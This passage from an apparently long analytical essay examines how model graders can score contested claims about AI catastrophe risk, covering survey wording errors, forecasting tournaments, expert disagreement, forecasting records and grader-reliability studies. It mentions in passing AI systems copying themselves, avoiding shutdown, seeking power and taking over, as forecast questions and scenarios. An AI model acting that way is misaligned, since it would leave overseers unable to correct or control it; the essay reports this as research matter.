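But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. The average answer was 23%. That is a predicted vote share, which is different from the chance of rapid progress. A pollster, for example, can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win.

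The institute had asked for a share of panellists, but it described the question in a footnote as if it were about what the panel would choose, and reported the answer as the chance that progress would be rapid. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the forum where the institute had posted its results, noticed the error. The blogger titotal then analysed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

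An example adapted from one by titotal shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed.

| What she is asked for | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| The share of panellists who will choose "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
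| The same share, scored by absolute error | 20% |

The 36% is the average share she expects (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). If answers are scored by absolute error, her best answer is the median share, which is 20% because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely. According to titotal, the institute used squared error.

We also can't work backwards from the published figure of 23% to an expert's own belief about rapid progress, because the result depends on how she expects panellists to answer. If the same expert had answered 23%, she would have to believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. If she instead expected 70% of panellists to choose "rapid" when it happened and none otherwise, the same answer would mean a chance of about 33%.

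It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. So even with a perfect formula for converting shares into chances, we couldn't work out what the panel believed.

The institute corrected its report and forum post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That lets the institute score this forecast, which it couldn't do with a direct one. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even a stubborn panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" provides useful information, because they still have to predict what the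 others will say. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal accepted this.

Titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel. This seems clearly better, because the first answer would show what experts believe and the institute could score the second.

The error is awkward for a grader because a writer who quoted the original report word for word would have matched the source but still been wrong about the experts. After the institute corrected its post, an automatically generated summary in the comments still gave the figure as a 23% chance. A model grader that found the summary first could mark the correct version wrong.

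A milder version of the problem appeared in 2026. In a heading in its article on timelines, the institute wrote that most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The panellists had estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did, and the median date was 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of the panel agreeing by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. A grader who checked only the heading would accept the claim that the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2050, even though the survey question doesn't support it.

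## Can debate or forecasting records show which experts to trust?

Even a perfect survey would show only what each camp believes. A grader who follows the third view also needs a reason to trust one camp more than the other. Debate could provide one if a camp's arguments persuade informed opponents, and forecasting records could if one camp has predicted AI better so far. Neither has given a grader good reason to favour either the worried group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12%. The records do show that most forecasters, especially superforecasters, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

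### Five months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate and another round of forecasts.

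Participants could win money for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For later dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
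| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The last three rows use the tournament's definition of extinction. The experts' median forecast is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100.

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Among superforecasters who didn't answer exactly zero, the highest estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. "Superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%" is therefore a poor description of what most superforecasters said. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

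The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even among the most active. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Experts dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

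Ideal reasoners who had heard each other's best arguments should have moved closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely for distant dates, when a wrong forecast would not soon embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern gives the explanation some support, but someone who sincerely thinks the danger is decades away would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

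Reciprocal scoring gives the sceptics only weak support. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24% for 2100, against 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other's opinions.

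The groups disagreed less about where to put resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the main threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. It would therefore be wrong to write that superforecasters dismiss the risk.

### Eleven against eleven

Scott Alexander suggested that some participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's next project, which gave people more time. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by people who disagree, that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and produced the 20% and 0.12% figures.

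Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

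The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The worried group moved closer to the sceptics, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of that change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. But the organisers had picked 22 people who disagreed strongly, so their failure to persuade each other is weak evidence about how an undecided researcher would respond.

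The definition of an existential catastrophe was also strict. It required extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy wouldn't count. Someone very worried about losing control of AI could therefore give a low probability.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

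The participants' main job was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most had to resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each question would narrow the gap between a worried participant and a sceptic. The invented forecasters from the fourth view, who were asked whether an AI system would run outside anyone's control for six months before the end of 2030, show how this works:

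| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| If the event happens | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| If it doesn't | 10% | 0.07% | 9.9 points |

The worried forecaster gave the event a 40% chance and the sceptic 5%. If we use the average, 22.5%, the expected gap afterwards is

0.225 × 34 + 0.775 × 9.9 ≈ 15.3 points,

so the question should close almost a quarter of the gap. It would do this only by not happening, since the event itself would push the two further apart.

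The best real question narrowed the disagreement much less. It asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

Good cruxes are scarce for a mathematical reason. A forecaster's estimates for if an event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, must average to their present estimate. If two forecasters give the event the same probability, the gap between their estimates cannot shrink on average, however much the answer would change each estimate. A question can bring the camps together only if they predict different answers to it, and in the 2022 tournament experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

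Individuals could still learn a lot from some questions. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. A question about that informative might concern an event with a 20% chance of happening. A worried person who put the risk of catastrophe at 25% would lower that estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

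But the two groups would mostly learn from different questions. The most informative questions for the worried participants were about research on making AI systems behave as intended, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Economic growth and many measures of AI's abilities, which take up much of the public debate, weren't strong cruxes for either group. Both groups would shift their views if they heard that their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume that their peers had seen important new evidence.

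### What the two groups disagree about

The groups agreed on more than you would expect from the headline numbers. Asked whether AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

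They disagreed much more about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. It isn't clear why the sceptics expect over three centuries between very capable AI and that point. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that people would still be needed for many unusual tasks.

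Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden human extinction unlikely. The worried group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that sceptics tend to see the world as more resilient.

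A grader can't look up which starting point is right. Most change is slow, and large mammals have gone extinct, but experts disagree about which of these facts is the better guide to AI. This is a disagreement about reference classes, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could settle it for AI extinction.

### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

Another way to choose between experts is to ask whether one side has studied the subject more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning. Most were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety.

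Many respondents barely knew the safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

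Among people familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. On this reading, a grader should trust the worried experts more because they have considered arguments that the others haven't. Some people plausibly do reject an oversimplified version of the danger. For example, someone who has never come across the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off has no particular reason to doubt that people could switch it off.

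The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried may choose to study AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in the field. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

A small group like this can produce most of the correlation. Suppose that 10 safety researchers average 1.6 on that statement and 100 other people average 3.3, close to Field's figures. Suppose also that the safety researchers average 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with the term and the others average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2 throughout. Even if familiarity made no difference within either group, the correlation across all 110 people would be about −0.18.

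Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but too little to rule out chance. I wouldn't read much into this, because the text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the questions after it.

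The safety researchers also knew less about some harder machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same kind of evidence to argue that ignorance of machine learning makes people worry. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

Field's results are easy to misreport. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the body of the paper, 21% knew it well or fairly well and at least 37% had heard of it. The experts also did not split cleanly into two camps. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

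### Equal scores from opposite mistakes

Forecasting records are a more promising test than vocabulary, because sceptics and worried experts can both accept the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which were 38 of the tournament's 172. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

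That overall tie hides a difference on AI. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
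| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the other group did. The results aren't independent, since one surprise about the pace of AI progress could explain all four. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

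The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In each case the superforecasters expected slower technological progress than the experts did, which helped their accuracy on hydrogen and carbon capture but hurt it on AI. Their expectation also fits the sceptics' assumption in the 2023 study that the world usually changes slowly. Expecting slow progress may work for most technologies but fail for AI, and an average over 38 questions wouldn't reveal that.

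Two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the existing trend, also did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Extending a trend requires no theory of how AI might kill people, so a good score on these questions needn't reflect any insight into catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute then found that accurate participants didn't lean towards either camp on long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the public sample, more accurate people tended to give lower risk estimates, but this was not true of experts or superforecasters, who are the people a grader would be choosing between.

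### Who saw AI progress coming?

Other comparisons focus on AI. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Most respondents were junior. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%. If worried people had a poor grasp of AI, it should have shown in these forecasts.

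| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

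The forecasters predicted most benchmarks well, but not hacking. Their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half. They were also too confident about revenue, since about 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure, when 80% should have.

The questions closest to danger were about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The forecasters' record here is mixed, and it covers a company's assessment of what its models could do, not the harm they caused.

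People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later got nearly the same scores on the benchmark questions. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI explains how this can happen. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks miss much of what matters. They would make the same forecasts for 2025 as someone who expects human-level AI soon, even though the two disagree about almost everything after that.

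Todd's October 2026 comparison covers more recent forecasts, and nearly everyone does worse in it. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most people did, but he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September.

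Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This gives graders some reason not to discount company leaders just because they have something to sell, since they also have access to unreleased models. However, Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many of them measure the same underlying surprise. He also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

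The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and may end in disaster, has also held up fairly well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The project has kept revising its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

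Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

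A grader shouldn't count this revision as a success for the worried camp yet, because it is a new forecast, not a result. It also depends heavily on one uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. But the forecast can be tested unusually soon, because we should know by the end of 2027 whether AI has replaced the best researchers. A miss should count in the group's record as much as a hit.

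### From capabilities to catastrophe

It is tempting to reason that the people who were right about AI's abilities are probably right about its dangers. The adversarial collaboration's own figures show why this doesn't follow. Imagine someone with the median sceptic's views, who gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 0.12% chance. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, this person must think that it would follow in

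0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

of the cases where powerful AI arrives. Even if new evidence made them certain that it would arrive, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The same evidence would move someone with the worried group's median views from 20% to about 22.7%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful, and benchmark scores say little about that.

The arrival date of human-level AI does matter, though. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. When the organisers told them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction, not necessarily caused by AI, was 1%. The AI experts' medians on the two questions were 2% and 6%. Fast progress is therefore a reason for both groups to worry more, but the experts' estimate would still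 be six times as high.

Predicting AI benchmark scores takes different knowledge from predicting an AI catastrophe. Someone who predicts a benchmark score can extrapolate from earlier scores and gets feedback within a year. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to judge what goals AI systems will develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well governments and companies will respond. An engineer could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores without having any special insight into these questions.

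We can write down how far a record on AI progress should affect trust about catastrophe. Call a camp *right* if its estimate of catastrophe is the better one. The odds in its favour should be multiplied by

P(it forecasts progress better, if it is right about catastrophe) ÷ P(it forecasts progress better, if it is wrong about catastrophe).

If those probabilities were 60% and 50%, a better record would move a grader from even odds to odds of 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. If they were equal, the record would make no difference. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly without first knowing which camp was right.

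### What a grader can do with the record

The forecasting record on AI progress is good enough to use. A grader should mark down a text that says forecasters have generally overhyped AI's abilities, since most underestimated benchmark scores and revenue. A text that relies on superforecasters to predict slow progress should mention that recent progress has been faster than they forecast. A grader can also reasonably give AI experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on this subject.

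A grader has no comparable reason to favour either camp on catastrophe. "Superforecasters have the best records, so the risk is below 1%" bases a conclusion about extinction on a record built mostly on geopolitics. "The people who saw fast progress coming are worried, so disaster is likely" makes the same mistake with a record on benchmarks. Both claims should lose points because their conclusions don't follow from the records they cite, whatever the true risk is.

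A lack of evidence about which camp is more reliable doesn't show that the two deserve equal weight or that the midpoint between their figures is accurate. The safer approach is to accept either camp's figure when the text attributes it to that camp, and to mark it down when the text presents it as established.

The dispute hasn't narrowed much in public either. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* cited a 25% estimate from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei alongside experts' 2% estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The two estimates cover different harms and periods, but few shared definitions would close the gap.

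The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the evidence will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The study by Rosenberg and colleagues also has questions due that year, but its authors leave open how much to trust a camp's forecasts for 2100 if it does well on them.

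## Can model graders handle contested claims?

Whichever view a rubric follows, a language model will usually have to apply it when there are many texts to grade. When experts have written down what to look for, the best model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. They do much worse when they have to supply the right answer themselves, as they would if asked whether a contested claim is true.

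### Applying an expert's rubric

The evidence for model graders is most favourable when the rubric leaves little to the grader's judgement. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A response might lose points, for example, for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

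To choose a model grader, the team had two experts and three models check responses to 101 of the tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The models' kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The best two models were about as good as a second expert, though by McHugh's stricter standard the experts' agreement with each other was just below adequate.

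These graders only had to decide whether a response met a criterion, and the experts had instructions to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way. "The response says who made the estimate" would qualify, unlike "The response gives an accurate estimate of the risk." A model could probably apply the first criterion well to a text on AI risk.

A good rubric also doesn't need elaborate machinery. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of giving a rubric to a model. They measured each grader's average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scoring scale. These are GPT-4.1's errors on two of the four sets of texts:

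| Method | School essays | Responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% |
| Prompt tuned automatically | 20.2% | 46.9% |

The fifth method, checking a list of items one at a time, seemed to help smaller models grade biology answers, but the differences could be due to chance. In a pilot, GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric was at least as accurate as six non-experts and cost less than a thousandth as much. Dev and colleagues split the rubric, so these results don't count against splitting a *text* into separate claims.

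The study took the experts' scores as correct throughout, which hides some disagreement. Each response to a harmful request got a single score from 0 to 3, the sum of three people's grades. A middling score could mean that the response was partly harmful or that the three people disagreed about it.

### When the grader doesn't know the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested graders that had no such rubric. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people judged each of the 1,200 responses three times. The dataset is called VERDICTS.

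Five of the models then graded the responses. Since they had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare a model's grading on questions it had got right with its grading on questions it had got wrong. This is how well GPT-4o agreed with people (kappa) when it had to pick the correct response from a pair:

| Reference answer supplied | Questions GPT-4o had got right | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
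|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without help, GPT-4o was poor at grading answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and consulting its own answer made its grading worse. Giving it a correct reference answer fixed most of the problem.

Graders did much worse with an incorrect reference than with none. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, their kappa for judging single responses was 0.69 with a person's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with one the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Bad references also occur by accident. Of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 came with a GPT-4 answer that was wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

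Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a grader can be trusted only if it can answer the question correctly on its own or has a correct reference answer. For a contested claim, nobody can show that either condition holds.

The models in this study are old, and newer ones can answer far more finance questions, which makes them better graders of settled claims. That improvement doesn't help much in grading claims about the chance of catastrophe, because there is no answer key to check a newer model's estimate against. The study also left out the 14% of cases in which the human judges reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure, and those are the cases most like contested claims.

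### Balanced answers, one-sided grades

A chatbot that gives careful, balanced answers about AI risk may not be a safe choice of grader. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that balance in answering questions doesn't carry over to grading answers. The Meta team collected about 900 questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political disputes. The closest to AI risk are 84 unsolved questions, such as whether parallel universes exist.

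Each model did four jobs. It answered the question itself, with the option of calling it debatable. It compared a short case for "yes" with a short case for "no" and could declare a tie. It scored the two cases separately from 0 to 10, and it judged a debate between two copies of itself. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on the unsolved questions, by calling the question debatable, declaring a tie or giving equal scores:

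| Model | Answering | Comparing two cases | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 0% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 2% | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 0% | 28% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 11% | 28% | 42% |

All five models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop. Part of the drop may be harmless. The graders were instructed to consider helpfulness and depth as well as accuracy, so a model could prefer the better-written case without judging its conclusion to be correct. Radharapu and colleagues found signs of this in the graders' explanations. But a score for factual accuracy shouldn't depend on how well each side's case is written.

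Graders also tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. A grader with this tendency would give verdicts on AI risk that depended on the wording of the question. Answering "no" to "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" would favour the sceptics, while answering "no" to "Can developers keep advanced AI under control?" would favour those who are worried about AI risk.

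### Graders that almost never abstain

A rubric could tell graders to abstain when they aren't sure. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested this option on 3,800 medical questions. Five models answered each question. Physicians and nine model graders then labelled the answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain".

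As the questions got harder, the physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers. The two that abstained more often, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, were the least accurate graders, and their abstentions had little to do with difficulty.

Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the nine model graders. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, it agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.694, close to the 0.709 that a typical physician reached against the other nine. It differed from the consensus on about 12% of those answers, yet it did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers in the study.

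This isn't proof of overconfidence. "Abstain" meant that the grader lacked the medical expertise to judge, and a model with broad medical knowledge may need that option less often than a neurologist grading an answer about skin disease. Contested claims require abstaining for a different reason, because even a grader that has read everything should decline to call a claim true if the experts are split. A rubric would have to define a "contested" label, and whoever writes it should test whether the model uses that label.

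### Correcting a known error rate

Mistakes by a grader don't have to ruin an overall score, as long as we know how often it makes each kind. Suppose a grader passes 90% of accurate claims and 30% of inaccurate ones. If a share *s* of the claims is accurate, the pass rate will be

0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.6*s*

An observed pass rate of 70% therefore implies that *s* = (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 67%. In general,

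share accurate = (observed pass rate − pass rate for inaccurate claims) ÷ (pass rate for accurate claims − pass rate for inaccurate claims)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates to show how raw scores mislead. A set with no accurate claims would still score 30%, and a fully accurate set would score only 90%. The raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the claims are accurate and too low when more are. A raw score of 50% becomes 33% after correction.

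People find the two rates by labeling a sample of claims and comparing their labels with the grader's. Relying on a sample adds uncertainty. With 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate claims in the sample, the 67% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, even if the model had graded millions of other claims.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get a more accurate estimate from a small sample. They estimate the grader's error rates and the final score together, and keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. In their tests this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. The reduction reached about 30% when they also separated cases by how confident the grader was. The method still needs human labels that everyone trusts.

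The correction also works badly when the two pass rates are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the example the difference is 0.6, so a one-point error in the pass rate shifts the result by 1.7 points. If the difference were 0.1, the same error would shift it by 10 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this difference can vary a lot even for one grader on one subject. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the difference was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct the other's scores can put the worse model ahead and make that result look certain.

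### Why the correction fails on contested claims

All these methods start from claims that people have already sorted correctly into accurate and inaccurate. Lee and colleagues say so in a footnote, where they assume that human graders either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Whether a contested claim is graded as accurate therefore depends on which procedure is chosen.

Suppose a worried panel and a sceptical panel label the same sample of contested claims and take opposite sides on every one. Judged by the worried panel's labels, the grader passes 90% of accurate claims and 30% of inaccurate ones. The sceptics' labels are the reverse, so by their labels the same grader passes 30% of accurate claims and 90% of inaccurate ones. It then passes 70% of the contested claims in a new set of articles:

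| Labels used for the correction | Calculation | Corrected share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried panel | (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) | 67% |
| Sceptical panel | (0.7 − 0.9) ÷ (0.3 − 0.9) | 33% |

Both calculations are correct, but each estimates the share of claims that one panel would accept, not the share that is true. Labelling more claims would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

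A grader's error rates on settled claims probably understate its error rates on contested ones, because VERDICTS suggests that a grader does better where it knows the answer. Applying the settled rates to contested claims would also be a bigger jump than applying rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers to the same questions, which was enough to reverse Fiedler's comparison.

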